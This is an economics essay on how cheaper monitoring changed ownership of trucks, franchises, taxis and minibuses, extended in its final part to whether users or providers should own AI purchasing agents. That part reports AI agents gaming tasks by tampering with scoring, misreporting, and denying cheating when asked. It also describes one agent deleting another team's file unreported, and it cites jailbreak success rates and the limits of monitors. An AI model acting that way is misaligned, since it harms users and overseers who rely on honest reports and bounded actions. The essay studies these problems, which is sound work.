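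Local labor markets are another possible cause. In the 2000 draft, Baker and Hubbard considered whether the Teamsters union had weakened faster in some regions, which could have led companies there both to install computers and to switch to company drivers. When they allowed for differences between states, the estimate for trip recorders on long trips fell by half. In the published paper, they report that doing so changed none of their results. In the draft, they also attributed about 75 percent of the decline on long trips to computers, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how one handles the data.

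### Results that don't fit

On trips under 50 miles, the estimate has the wrong sign, meaning driver ownership fell less, or even rose, where more trucks got computers. The main sample has only 38 short-trip segments, too few to conclude much, but the wrong-signed estimate is statistically significant in the larger sample.

Baker and Hubbard attribute the result to the way they had to group the trucks. In a short-trip segment where careless driving is costly, some companies might install computers and others might rely on owner-operators, so the segment would have many of both. Another segment, where driving style hardly matters, would have few of either. Comparing the two segments would suggest that computers and owner-operators are used together, even if no owner-operator's truck has a computer.

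Baker and Hubbard had some evidence for this. Among individual trucks making short trips in 1992, those with computers were more likely to have company drivers, as the theory predicts. The relationship reversed only when they grouped the trucks into segments. For medium and long trips, the grouped and individual figures agreed. This is a reasonable case for ignoring the short-trip estimates, but it leaves the study with no usable evidence on how ownership changed for local work.

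A simpler calculation, which uses the change in the percentage of company drivers instead of ratios and logarithms, also gives a much weaker result. Across all 3,676 segments, 20 percent adoption was associated with a shift of only half a percentage point toward company drivers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Baker and Hubbard respond that nearly half of the segments had no owner-operators in either year. The owner-operator share in those segments couldn't fall any further, however attractive company ownership became, so including them pulls the estimate toward zero.

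That explains why the number is small, but explains less well why the same calculation gives a smaller effect on long trips than on medium ones, although neither figure is precise. Among the 426 segments with both kinds of driver, the simple calculation gives a shift of about 0.9 percentage points, which is close to the main result but again too imprecise to rule out zero. The evidence for an effect therefore comes mostly from markets where companies already used both arrangements.

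### Did people drive better?

If monitoring changed ownership by making company drivers more careful, their trucks should have used less fuel. Baker and Hubbard compared the fuel economy of trucks in 1992, adjusting for make, age, engine, weight, maintenance and other differences. On long trips, company drivers with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without onboard computers. The gain for owner-operators was 0.13. Owner-operators already had a reason to drive well, so Baker and Hubbard attribute their gain to better maintenance. They attribute the other 0.16 of the company drivers' gain to better driving.

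At the assumed fuel price of $1 a gallon, an extra 0.16 miles per gallon would save about $620 a year on a truck that covers 100,000 miles, which is more than the price of a trip recorder. But the comparison is unreliable because few owner-operators had one. The difference is also significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. There was no such difference with the advanced device, perhaps because many companies bought it to coordinate their trucks.

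Company drivers without computers used no more fuel than owner-operators on medium and long trips. This is a bigger problem for the theory, because if ownership makes people drive more carefully, the company drivers should have used more. One possible reason is that companies put computers where driving was worst, leaving the more careful drivers without them. Baker and Hubbard argue that the drivers who got computers were worse to begin with, so their own estimate of how much the computers improved driving is too low.

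### Own fleet or hired carrier

About half of American tractor-trailers belong to companies whose main business isn't trucking, such as grocers, and which use the trucks to ship their own goods. In their 2003 paper, Baker and Hubbard asked when such a shipper should own trucks and when it should hire a carrier, a company that hauls other people's goods. In this case, monitoring shifted ownership toward the shipper.

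A shipper with its own truck can tell the driver to wait at the loading dock or help a shop unpack, but if it hires a truck, it has to negotiate for this work. Drivers who deliver to shops may handle up to 40,000 pounds of cargo a day, which makes it hard to plan the truck's next trip. Dispatchers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict when a simple delivery would end to within half an hour, but needed a window of two to three hours if the driver had a lot of other work.

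Hired carriers are better at keeping trucks full because they look for loads on behalf of many customers and have more to gain from finding one. Suppose a return load is worth an extra $400. A carrier that owns the truck can use that load even if talks with the original shipper fail, so under the bargaining rule from the previous section it gets ½ × 400 + ½ × 400 = $400. A broker who finds loads for a shipper's own truck has no truck to put them on if talks fail, so the broker gets only ½ × 0 + ½ × 400 = $200. In Baker and Hubbard's model, the carrier therefore searches twice as hard, but it also wastes some effort lining up other customers to strengthen its bargaining position.

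On-board computers can favor either shipper ownership or hired carriers, depending on what they do. Trip recorders show how long the driver spent at each stop, which makes it easier to manage a driver who also handles cargo. That favors shipper ownership. Location reports and messages make it easier to find the next load and redirect the truck, which favors hired carriers because they search hardest for loads.

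Baker and Hubbard tested this with the surveys of 1987, 1992 and 1997, which covered 21,236, 32,015 and 18,856 tractor-trailers. The share of trucks in shippers' own fleets rose from 50.1 percent in 1987 to 54.6 percent in 1992, then fell to 51.7 percent in 1997. These are large changes for this industry, where even deregulation around 1980 had shifted the share by no more than about 2 points. Trip recorders made up nearly half of the computers installed before 1992, but almost all of the growth after that was in the advanced device.

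The same pattern appears when Baker and Hubbard sort market segments by the kind of computer that spread there in each period:

| Segments | Shippers' share, 1987 to 1992 | Shippers' share, 1992 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Few new computers | 54% to 54% | 57% to 55% |
| Mostly trip recorders | 50% to 54% | 50% to 54% |
| Mostly advanced devices | 33% to 32% | 42% to 39% |

The main estimates follow the 2,773 segments that had trucks in all three surveys. In segments where 20 percent more of the trucks had trip recorders, the shippers' share rose by about 2 percentage points more than elsewhere. Replacing those trip recorders with advanced devices was associated with a 3-point shift toward hired carriers. The net effect of the advanced devices was therefore a shift of about 1 point toward hired carriers, because the effect of their location and messaging features outweighed that of their monitoring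 features.

If monitoring works by making it easier to manage jobs that combine driving with handling cargo, it should matter only where drivers do both, and this is roughly what happened. For packaged food and mixed cargo, which drivers often unload at shops, 20 percent adoption of trip recorders was associated with a shift of about 3 percentage points toward shippers' own fleets. For raw materials and bulky goods, which drivers rarely handle, there was almost no shift. This difference is harder to explain by a general trend toward owning trucks.

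Baker and Hubbard were less successful at establishing cause and effect here than in the study of drivers. They used, among other things, how much a truck drove outside its home state, since computers simplify the records for state fuel taxes. But driving out of state made both devices more attractive, so the test couldn't separate the effect of monitoring from that of coordination. It did support the finding that the advanced device as a whole moved work toward hired carriers, and did so less where drivers handled cargo.

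The overall size of the effect is also uncertain. In the ordinary estimates, the effects of the two devices roughly canceled out before 1992, and computers then caused about 1 point of the 2.9-point fall in shippers' share by 1997. The instrumental-variable estimates are much larger and imply that the share would have risen to almost 60 percent without computers. Baker and Hubbard put little weight on these totals and more on the direction of each effect.

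### Why one device moved ownership both ways

Better communication led shippers to outsource more of their trucking, whereas historians such as Alfred Chandler have argued that the telegraph made large, integrated companies possible by letting managers coordinate work over long distances. Baker and Hubbard's explanation is that better information about location helps hired carriers most, because markets are good at matching scattered trucks with scattered loads, while better information about drivers helps shippers who employ their own, because firms are good at balancing the different parts of a complicated job. They concluded that information technology had made trucking firms larger in some cases and smaller in others.

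The direction in which ownership moves also depends on which two parties are choosing. In the study of drivers, the larger sample suggests that location and messaging features moved ownership of trucks from drivers to companies, as monitoring did. Between shippers and carriers, the two effects moved ownership in opposite directions. Hubbard (2008), in *Firm Boundaries (Empirical Studies)*, a survey of the wider research, calls the links between subcontracting, contracts and the division of work "subtle".

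Like the furniture maker with its purchasing agent, a shipper is a customer deciding whether to own a machine or hire a company that runs one. When drivers became easier to monitor, more shippers chose to own the truck. Fewer drivers owned their trucks because the computers recorded the drivers' own conduct. Cheaper monitoring can therefore favor either the customer or the supplier, depending on whose work it reveals and who can use the device's other data.

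## Evidence from other industries

Anderson and Schmittlein (1984) predicted that manufacturers would employ their own salespeople where performance was hard to monitor. Brickley and Dark (1987) made the opposite prediction for franchise chains, expecting that where monitoring was costly, chains would leave outlets to franchisees, who run them as their own businesses. Both predictions held up. Lafontaine and Slade (2013), in *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, concluded that the findings are compatible because the sales studies measured how hard it is to judge a person's results, while the franchising studies measured how hard it is to watch what the person does.

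### Judging results and watching conduct

A manufacturer can sell through its own employees or through independent representatives, who work on commission. Anderson and Schmittlein asked managers at electronic component makers whether individual salespeople's results were very difficult to measure fairly. Manufacturers whose managers agreed were more likely to use employees. Anderson's follow-up, *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985), covered 13 manufacturers and 159 sales districts. Employees were more common where people sold in teams, where sales records were inaccurate and where the figures alone were not enough for a fair evaluation. They were also more common where duties other than selling were important, as the multitask argument predicts.

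A franchise chain can easily count each outlet's sales, but someone has to visit to taste the food, check that the kitchen is clean and see when the staff turn up. Brickley and Dark found that outlets farther from the office that monitored them were more likely to be franchises. Minkler (1990) found the same for Taco Bell restaurants in northern California and western Nevada. When visits are expensive, a chain can instead let the operator keep the outlet's profit, which gives the operator a reason to run it well.

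Lafontaine and Slade put both cases into one model. A company learns about a worker's effort from sales, which also depend on luck, and from direct observation, which also contains errors. It pays a fixed wage, a commission on sales and a bonus based on what it observes. If luck and observation errors are unrelated, the best commission rate is:

commission rate = 1 ÷ (1 + r × S + S ÷ D)

Here S is the variance in sales due to luck, D is the variance of the errors in observation, and r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. If all three equal 1, the worker's commission is a third of each extra dollar of sales. If better inspections reduce D to a quarter, the commission falls to a sixth, because the company can base more of the pay on what it observes. If better records reduce S to a quarter instead, the commission rises to two thirds. Lafontaine and Slade treat a high commission as a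 step toward an independent business and a low one as a step toward employment.

Cheaper verification of results favors using independent businesses, while cheaper monitoring of conduct favors bringing the work in-house. This would explain why trip recorders, which record drivers' conduct, shifted truck ownership from drivers to companies.

The model does not fit another set of findings, though. It implies that companies should run outlets themselves where sales depend more on luck, to protect the operator from risk. Of the seven studies of this question that Lafontaine and Slade list, three found a statistically significant relationship, and in all three, riskier businesses were more likely to be franchises. Lafontaine and Slade suggest that franchising itself makes sales vary more, because franchisees know their local market and have more reason to respond to it.

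That explanation also casts some doubt on the distance results. A chain may franchise a remote outlet because visits are expensive, or because nobody at headquarters knows the town. Lafontaine and Slade's tables give the direction and statistical significance of each result but not its size, so they don't show how many outlets would change hands if visits cost half as much.

The two groups of studies also measure different outcomes. The sales studies are about employment, with no large asset at stake. The franchising studies are about who owns the outlet's business and keeps its profit. However, a franchisee has much less control than an ordinary owner because the chain sets the menu and owns the brand.

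### What an oil company can see

Gasoline stations allow a closer comparison because they sell the same product, but their operators can do very different work. Some only take payments from a kiosk, while others also repair cars. An oil company can run a station with its own employees or leave it to a dealer, who keeps more of the profit and makes more of the decisions.

*Contractual Form, Retail Price, and Asset Characteristics in Gasoline Retailing* (Shepard, 1993) compared the contracts, facilities and prices of gas stations in eastern Massachusetts. Oil companies chose contracts with strong incentives and less direct control where a station's facilities made unobservable effort important, and kept more direct control where observable effort mattered more.

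Lafontaine and Slade report that gas stations with repair bays were significantly more likely to be run by dealers. Full service at the pump had an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. One plausible reason is that an oil company can easily find out whether someone is pumping gas, but can't easily tell whether a mechanic has diagnosed an engine noise correctly, even with a camera over the repair bay.

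Later studies found the same relationship elsewhere. Slade (1996) found it in Vancouver, for both repair bays and full service. *The Choice of Organizational Form in Gasoline Retailing*, by Blass and Carlton, draws on a national database of newly built American stations and reports that stations with more repair bays were more likely to be run by independent dealers. Blass and Carlton also noted that refiners had been taking over the operation of more stations. They concluded that the reason was efficiency, not an attempt to drive dealers out of business, as critics believed.

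These studies compared stations where the work was easier or harder to observe, and none followed a station before and after monitoring became cheaper. They also measured the form of the contract more than ownership of the asset, since a dealer may lease the station from the oil company and hold much of the residual claim on the business without owning the land or the pumps.

### Taxi fleets with dispatch computers

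In *Information Technology, Productivity, and Asset Ownership*, Rawley and Simcoe (2012) tracked who owned the vehicles at 244 American taxi firms that operated in both 1992 and 1997, a period when many fleets were installing computers to assign passengers to cabs. Some drivers own their cabs and pay the fleet for dispatching, while others rent both the cab and the dispatch service.

| Taxi firms | Fleet-owned cabs, 1992 | Fleet-owned cabs, 1997 |
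|---|---|---|
| 87 that adopted dispatch computers | 86% | 69% |
| 157 that did not | 91% | 62% |

Fleet ownership fell in both groups, but by 12 percentage points less among the firms that bought computers. Although this resembles the trucking result, where computers were also associated with company ownership, Rawley and Simcoe argue that monitoring had little to do with it. Taxi drivers almost always pay the fleet a fixed fee and keep the fares, even when they don't own the cab, so the fleet has little reason to check how hard they work.

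They attribute this to the computers helping inexperienced drivers most. Suppose an experienced driver keeps a cab busy 80 percent of the time without help, and a newcomer finds no passengers at all. A dispatch system that fills half of a driver's empty time raises the newcomer's figure from 0 to 50 percent, but the experienced driver's only from 80 to 90. The fleet can therefore earn more by buying cabs and renting them to newcomers than by selling dispatching to experts.

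A driver who rents a cab still has little reason to spare the engine, and Baker and Hubbard emphasized this kind of carelessness in trucking. But the systems that Rawley and Simcoe describe reported a cab's location and when the meter was running, which reveals little about wear. Bargaining over the equipment also didn't seem to be a serious obstacle, since drivers owned 31 percent of the cabs in fleets that had computers, and many fleets charged them extra for the service.

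To test whether adopting computers caused fleet ownership to rise, Rawley and Simcoe used population density and the size of other local fleets to predict which firms would adopt them, and again found that adoption raised fleet ownership. The test is questionable because density also affects how many passengers hail cabs on the street, which may influence whether drivers want to own their cabs. The sample also leans toward large fleets. Still, the study is a reason for caution about the trucking evidence, because vehicle ownership can shift after a company installs computers even if nobody uses them to watch the drivers.

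### An experiment with Nairobi minibuses

Companies that buy monitoring equipment usually differ from those that don't, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of monitoring. *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2019) avoided this problem with a randomized experiment on 255 minibuses in Nairobi. Drivers there operate the minibuses and pay the owners out of the day's fares. An owner who isn't on board can't easily tell how long the driver worked or whether the minibus left its route for a bumpy shortcut.

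The researchers fitted minibuses with trackers and randomly chose which owners could see the data in a phone app. The other owners got the data only six months later. Because all the minibuses had trackers, any difference between the groups came from the owners' access to the data.

According to CEPR, a European network of economists, owners with the app lowered the payment they demanded from drivers. In return, drivers worked longer hours and did less of the driving that leads to repairs. The published version, *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), reports that the owners' costs fell and their profits rose, and it gives suggestive evidence that some of their businesses expanded.

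The drivers may have benefited as well. The researchers reported on a World Bank blog that, in a survey after the experiment, 65 percent of drivers said the tracker made their job easier and 26 percent said nothing had changed. Many mentioned the owner's trust. Passengers and other road users gained less, because unsafe driving stayed as frequent as before even though owners received information about it. Leaving the route damaged the owner's minibus, while much of the danger from speeding fell on other people.

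This is the best evidence in any of these industries that monitoring changes how people work together, but it concerns contract terms rather than ownership. The same people owned the minibuses before and after the app was installed. If businesses expanded by adding minibuses for other people to drive, that would agree with the trucking result, since better monitoring would have made it easier to own a vehicle without driving it. The evidence of expansion is too tentative to show whether this happened.

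### Monitoring people who own their tools

Monitoring can also help a company control work without owning the equipment or employing the workers. David Weil argues in *The Fissured Workplace* (2014) that large companies handed work to franchisees and contractors but held them to detailed standards, and that information technology made it cheaper to check compliance. A hotel chain, for example, can specify how a franchisee's staff should clean a room and send an inspector to check, without employing the cleaners itself.

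This is consistent with the finding that chains run more of the outlets they can monitor cheaply. Brickley and Dark compared outlets within an existing franchise system, while Weil wrote about companies that might not have handed the work over at all if they couldn't check it.

In ride-hailing, drivers usually supply their own cars and pay for fuel and repairs, while the app assigns trips, records routes and collects passengers' ratings. Ride-hailing companies thus dispatch cars better than the taxi fleets of the 1990s did, but they mostly leave ownership to drivers.

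Lafontaine and Slade's model suggests one reason ride-hailing drivers often own their cars. The app records every fare, so the company knows what the driver earned and can take its share. A driver who owns the car also pays for the wear caused by rough driving, so the company has less need to monitor it. Other differences from taxis matter too, since many people already have a car they can use for a few hours of driving a week, whereas a taxi often needs a special permit. The comparison shows that close monitoring and driver ownership can go together, but it can't show that monitoring caused drivers to own their cars.

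On December 18, 2017, the US government began requiring nearly all semi-trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which record drivers' working hours and are harder to falsify than paper logbooks. Some companies also use the devices to monitor their owner-operators, who drive their own trucks. Shortly before the rule took effect, the magazine Heavy Duty Trucking told owner-operators under contract that they would probably have to use whatever brand and model the company chose. The company could then get the hours data without owning the truck.

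Large companies mostly used such devices already, so the rule mainly affected small ones. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the worst violations of working-hour limits fell by about 36 percent soon after the rule began, and by more than half once inspectors enforced it strictly. The government had also wanted fewer accidents caused by fatigue, but the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that the rule did not have all its intended effects. Under the multitask argument, one possible reason is that the rule makes only part of the job visible, so drivers who can no longer work past the limits may drive faster instead.

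It is unclear whether the rule made owner-operators give up their trucks. DAT Solutions runs online boards where truckers find loads. Pitz, writing for the company, reported that 30 percent of users surveyed before the rule said they would leave the industry. Most respondents were owner-operators and small companies. The number of active companies on DAT's boards then grew faster than before. But the economy was strong, and rebuilding after two hurricanes helped push freight rates to record highs, so drivers had unusually good reasons to stay.

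Owner-operators were still common years later. *Pricing the Right to Renege in Search Markets* (2025) cites federal figures showing that over 55 percent of trucking companies had only one truck in 2023. This percentage counts each company once, whatever its size, so it can't be compared with Baker and Hubbard's figures, which are based on trucks. None of these studies isolated the rule's effect on who owned trucks.

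Some evidence even contradicts the idea that owners take better care of their vehicles. The University of Arkansas' *Miller, Golicic, and Fugate Analyze Trucking Safety* describes research in which companies that used more owner-operators had more maintenance and working-hours violations. Perhaps owners look after what affects fuel costs and resale value but postpone other repairs when money is short. Whatever the reason, ownership doesn't guarantee the maintenance that keeps other people on the road safe.

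Tax and employment law complicate all of these comparisons. Rawley and Simcoe note that taxi firms save payroll taxes by treating drivers as independent contractors, which is one reason they give drivers so much freedom. MHL News has reported that electronic monitoring may strengthen the argument that truck drivers are employees. A company may therefore avoid monitoring that would pay for itself, or leave the vehicle with the driver to save tax.

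### Whose conduct, and who sees it

The studies differ both in what monitoring revealed and in what could change as a result:

| Setting | What someone could observe | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics sales | Individual results | Employment | Clearer results went with independent representatives |
| Franchise chains | Conduct at the outlet | Ownership of the outlet's business | Cheaper visits went with company ownership |
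| Gasoline stations | Some tasks but not others | Contract form | Observable work went with direct control |
| Taxi fleets | Location and meter use | Ownership of cabs | Computers went with fleet ownership, probably for other reasons |
| Nairobi minibuses | Hours, route and driving | Contract terms | Owners demanded lower payments |
| Logging rule | Working hours | Compliance | Fewer violations of the hours rules |

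Monitoring is most likely to change who owns a business or asset when it reveals the behavior that the existing ownership was meant to control. Franchisees keep their outlet's profit partly because the chain can't watch them, so cheap inspection visits give the chain one less reason to franchise. A logging device in a truck doesn't change an owner-operator's main reasons for owning it, because the device doesn't record how hard the driver brakes and the driver can still refuse a load.

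Who gets the information and what they can do with it also matter. The Nairobi trackers changed contracts only where the owner could see the data, and the owner could respond by changing the driver's payment. An inspector who reads a truck's log can impose a penalty but doesn't buy or sell the truck. A ride-hailing company can stop sending passengers to a driver with poor ratings without owning the car.

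Modern software often records both conduct and results, which makes its effect on ownership harder to predict. In Lafontaine and Slade's formula, the commission is a third when r, S and D all equal 1. If S and D both fall to a quarter, the commission rises to about 44 percent. In this model, equal improvements in both kinds of information slightly favor independent businesses, even though better information about conduct alone would favor bringing the work in-house.

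## Whether the trucking argument applies to AI agents

Nobody appears to have measured whether cheaper monitoring changes who owns AI agents, so the trucking evidence applies to them only by analogy. The analogy rests on an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone's conduct affects how much value the system produces.
2. The parties could not put that conduct into a contract, because nobody could observe and prove it.
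3. They made the user the owner to solve this problem.
4. Cheaper monitoring now solves the problem without user ownership.
5. User ownership has other costs, which monitoring does not reduce.
6. Therefore the provider should own the system.

The trucks that Baker and Hubbard studied fit every part of the argument. Careless driving was the hidden conduct, and refused loads were the problem that monitoring did not remove. The argument is easy to follow in trucking because the driver uses the truck, might own it, and is the person whose conduct matters.

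With an AI agent, these roles are separate. The furniture maker uses the purchasing agent, the model picks the suppliers, and the provider trained the model and can replace it. Each affects the result in ways that are hard to see from outside, and the argument leads to different answers depending on which one is treated as the driver.

### The user as the driver

A truck loses value when someone drives it badly, but a model doesn't wear out, because producing even a million quotes leaves its weights unchanged. Careless use can still waste the provider's computing time and damage the provider's reputation with suppliers.

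Computing time hardly fits the argument, because the parties could always put it into a contract. The provider's machines count it automatically, and the provider can charge for every unit. The agent's standing with suppliers is closer to wear on a truck. In the earlier example, the furniture maker's pointless requests led suppliers to block the provider's agent for its other customers too. If logs let the provider prove and limit such requests, the trucking argument applies much as it did to speeding, and cheap enough monitoring favors the provider.

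Even so, the damage spreads only because suppliers can't tell one customer's requests from another's. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) discusses proposals for identifiers that would show when an AI agent is involved in an activity. If an identifier also showed whom the agent works for, the sawmill could block the furniture maker alone. The furniture maker would then suffer the consequences of its own carelessness no matter who owned the agent, so this reason for choosing one owner over the other would disappear.

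The trucking argument doesn't apply to deliberate abuse. Suppose the furniture maker has the agent send bogus inquiries to a rival's suppliers. Owning the agent would give the furniture maker no reason to stop, since the harm falls on other people. User ownership never solved this problem, so monitoring can't be replacing it here.

The provider does have an advantage here because it can cut the user off. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup launched in December 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried fifty times would have about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95 percent chance against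 Neon. A provider that sees the attempts can close the account after the fifth, whereas the developer of a model that runs on the user's own machine never learns of them. This is a good reason for provider control over dangerous uses, but it depends on the power to stop someone, which played no part in the case of the speeding driver.

Another difference is that many truck drivers owned their trucks before monitoring became cheaper, whereas most prominent AI agents already run on models from a few companies. Few firms can therefore have chosen to own an agent to make themselves more careful with it. Those that did choose ownership may have wanted to keep their records private, and closer monitoring by the provider would then give them another reason to avoid its agents.

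### The model as the driver

The model might seem to be the driver's counterpart, since it does the purchasing. If the furniture maker wants three fresh quotes before each order, and the agent gets one and copies the other two from last month's records, it is acting much like a driver who speeds between stops and still arrives on time.

But AI agents have no counterpart to the owner-operator, who drives gently to protect the truck's value. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say robots "don't necessarily care about money", and argues that bonuses, fines and damage to reputation may therefore have no effect on an AI agent. Developers could try to make agents care about money, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's objection that a program with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. For example, a purchasing agent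 that wanted savings of its own would have a reason to take a kickback from the sawmill.

Kolt adds that the trouble with AI agents is often a lack of competence, whereas the theory of incentives deals with a lack of motivation. An agent that has only seen timber priced by the board may misread a price per bundle and order ten times too much, and giving it a share of the firm's profit would not prevent that mistake.

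*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) makes the opposite assumption. In Ray's mathematical model, AI agents are worse off when they use more resources, and they respond to rewards and penalties. An AI supervisor can measure their output more accurately by working harder, but it also needs a reward for doing so. Ray finds that when conditions change, the designer should change the number of agents, not their rewards.

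This would make AI agents much more like truck drivers, but only if they keep learning from rewards as they work. If the purchasing agent's weights stay fixed between updates, a monthly bonus can't change them. Rewards do shape a model during training, but the provider sets those rewards.

Ownership therefore gives the model no reason to behave differently, but it does affect who loses money when the model behaves badly and who can correct the model.

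### Agents that do not shirk

Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers might partly avoid this problem. Most people dislike work, but developers could design an AI agent's reward function, the rule that scores its behavior in training, so that the agent doesn't shirk. Monitoring and enforcement would then be unnecessary. If that is right, the trucking argument doesn't apply, because there is no bad conduct for ownership or monitoring to correct.

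Later in the same chapter, Hadfield and Koh add that advanced AI may be harder to control because it is opaque and may not pursue the goals its designers intended. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The training also changed behavior unrelated to code, and the model suggested hiring an assassin to a user who was having trouble with a spouse.

Gray Swan's tracker gives an idea of how much bad conduct remains by reporting how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

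| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The agent deleted the file as a shortcut to its goal, much as the bookkeeper with a bonus for each check stopped teaching the agent about suppliers. Nothing suggests that it disliked work. So even if Hadfield and Koh are right about shirking, users would still need to watch for cheating, though Astra's low rate suggests that developers can remove much of the cheating.

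The exact figures deserve some caution. Faisal reports wide margins of error, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and says that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates come from test scenarios, so they don't predict how many timber orders would go wrong.

Other tests also found cheating, at least on computer security tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, used an AI monitor to read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions. AISI warned that the monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

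Suppose the furniture maker places 100 orders a month and loses €50 on each order on which the agent cheats. Suppose too, purely for illustration, that the rates in the table apply. The firm would lose €40 a month with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it can only rent, and €830 a month with the best of the open-weight models, which it could own. Renting would therefore reduce its losses from cheating by €790 a month.

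Suppose a new tool catches 90 percent of those orders in time, wherever the agent runs. The losses fall to €4 and €83, and the rented model's advantage shrinks to €79. Cheaper monitoring has made user ownership more attractive, the opposite of what happened in trucking. The tool saves the most for whoever has the worse-behaved agent, which here is the firm with its own model. But renting doesn't guarantee a better-behaved agent. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed models, cheated more than any of the four open-weight ones.

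A tool that good may not exist. Kolt doubts that people can keep up with agents that act very quickly and in large numbers, and points out that some of the agents' work, such as running an online shop, is hard to evaluate. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they can fail in the same ways.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a more hopeful picture. Twenty-five of its incidents involved both overreach and deception by an agent, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But the agent didn't effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the collection can't include incidents that nobody noticed. And according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warned that more capable models could cheat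 in ways that are harder to detect.

Catching a bad order also doesn't prevent the next one. A trucking company can dock a careless driver's pay, but to correct an AI agent, someone has to change its instructions, software or model. Instructions are the easiest for the furniture maker to change. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The cheating also shifted from looking up answers online toward probing the systems that ran the test, which may be harder for an ordinary user to notice.

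If instructions aren't enough, someone has to retrain the model. The provider is much better able to do that than a furniture maker with twenty employees, even one that has its own copy of the weights. This favors provider control, but only of the weights. A firm that runs its own agent software and calls the provider's model also gets the improved model, and it keeps control of its accounts and records.

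### The provider as the driver

Much of what the provider does is hidden as well. It decides what data to train on, how thoroughly to test an update, and whether to run the purchasing agent on an expensive model or a cheap one. Hadfield and Koh call the most advanced models "doubly-inscrutable", because nobody fully understands how training produces a model's behavior and the companies keep the details of training secret. Kolt notes that developers know what data they used, can read an agent's intermediate reasoning, and can run experiments on the agent. The furniture maker's log may show that the agent started favoring large suppliers, but not what the provider changed the day before.

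Gray Swan's figures suggest that such decisions can matter a lot. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, so an update can greatly reduce cheating. But a provider that replaced Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 3.8 Flash would raise the rate from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Kolt also describes a negotiation in which the buyer and seller use agents from the same company. If the sawmill and the furniture maker had the same provider, the furniture maker couldn't easily tell whether its agent was bargaining as hard as it could.

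In trucking, the driver owned the truck when the driver's conduct was hidden, and monitoring let the other party own it instead. If the hidden conduct is the AI provider's, the same reasoning can move ownership to the user. Suppose the provider can test each update on the kind of orders the furniture maker places. Skipping the tests costs the furniture maker 6 more than running them would cost the provider, but a provider paid a flat fee has little reason to run them.

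The provider would run them if it fully owned the purchasing system and so bore the loss from bad orders. But then it would also have the final say on purchases, and the furniture maker would have to bargain with it whenever production plans changed. If that bargaining costs 4, the provider should own the system, because 4 is less than 6.

The furniture maker then buys a tool for 1 that reruns fifty old orders after each update and records any drop in quality. With this tool, the furniture maker can own the system, hire the provider to maintain it, and pay only for updates that pass this test. User ownership now costs 1, while provider ownership still costs 4, so the furniture maker should own the system.

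But the result depends on how the firm handled the problem before. Suppose it ran a downloaded model that nobody else could update, because missing improvements worth 5 was better than losing 6 from untested updates. With the new tool, it can rent the agent and pay only for updates that pass, at a cost of 1, so the same tool leads it to give up its own agent. A firm that was already renting and putting up with bad updates would keep renting and get better service.

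The tool also has to reveal the conduct that matters. Testing the agent on fifty old orders would show whether an update made it worse at comparing prices, but might miss a bias against suppliers the firm has never used. To detect training decisions that don't affect how the agent handles familiar orders, the user would need information about the training itself.

### What copying changes

Driver ownership had drawbacks in trucking largely because a truck can be in only one place. An owner-operator who turns down a load in Dallas may leave the dispatcher with no other truck nearby. If the furniture maker won't let anyone else use its copy of an open-weight model, the provider can start another copy, so refusing gives the furniture maker little bargaining power. The fifth premise, that user ownership has drawbacks that monitoring does not reduce, is therefore weaker for agents than for trucks.

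Some of those costs remain because not everything in the system can be copied. If the varnish supplier allows one automated account per customer, whoever controls that account can hold up everyone else, as the driver in Dallas could. A provider can also exclude users from its weights by keeping them secret, even though copying the file would cost almost nothing. And a provider that wants to change how a user-owned agent logs in still needs the user's consent.

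Copying can also protect the furniture maker's investment even if it doesn't own the agent. In the earlier example, the firm would tailor a rented agent if it could keep a quarter of the benefit after leaving the provider. A contract that let it take a copy of its notes, test cases and settings might preserve that much. A trucking company and a driver couldn't make a similar contract, because a truck can't be copied and only one of them can keep it. But letting the firm also copy what the provider had built specially for it would give the provider less reason to build it.

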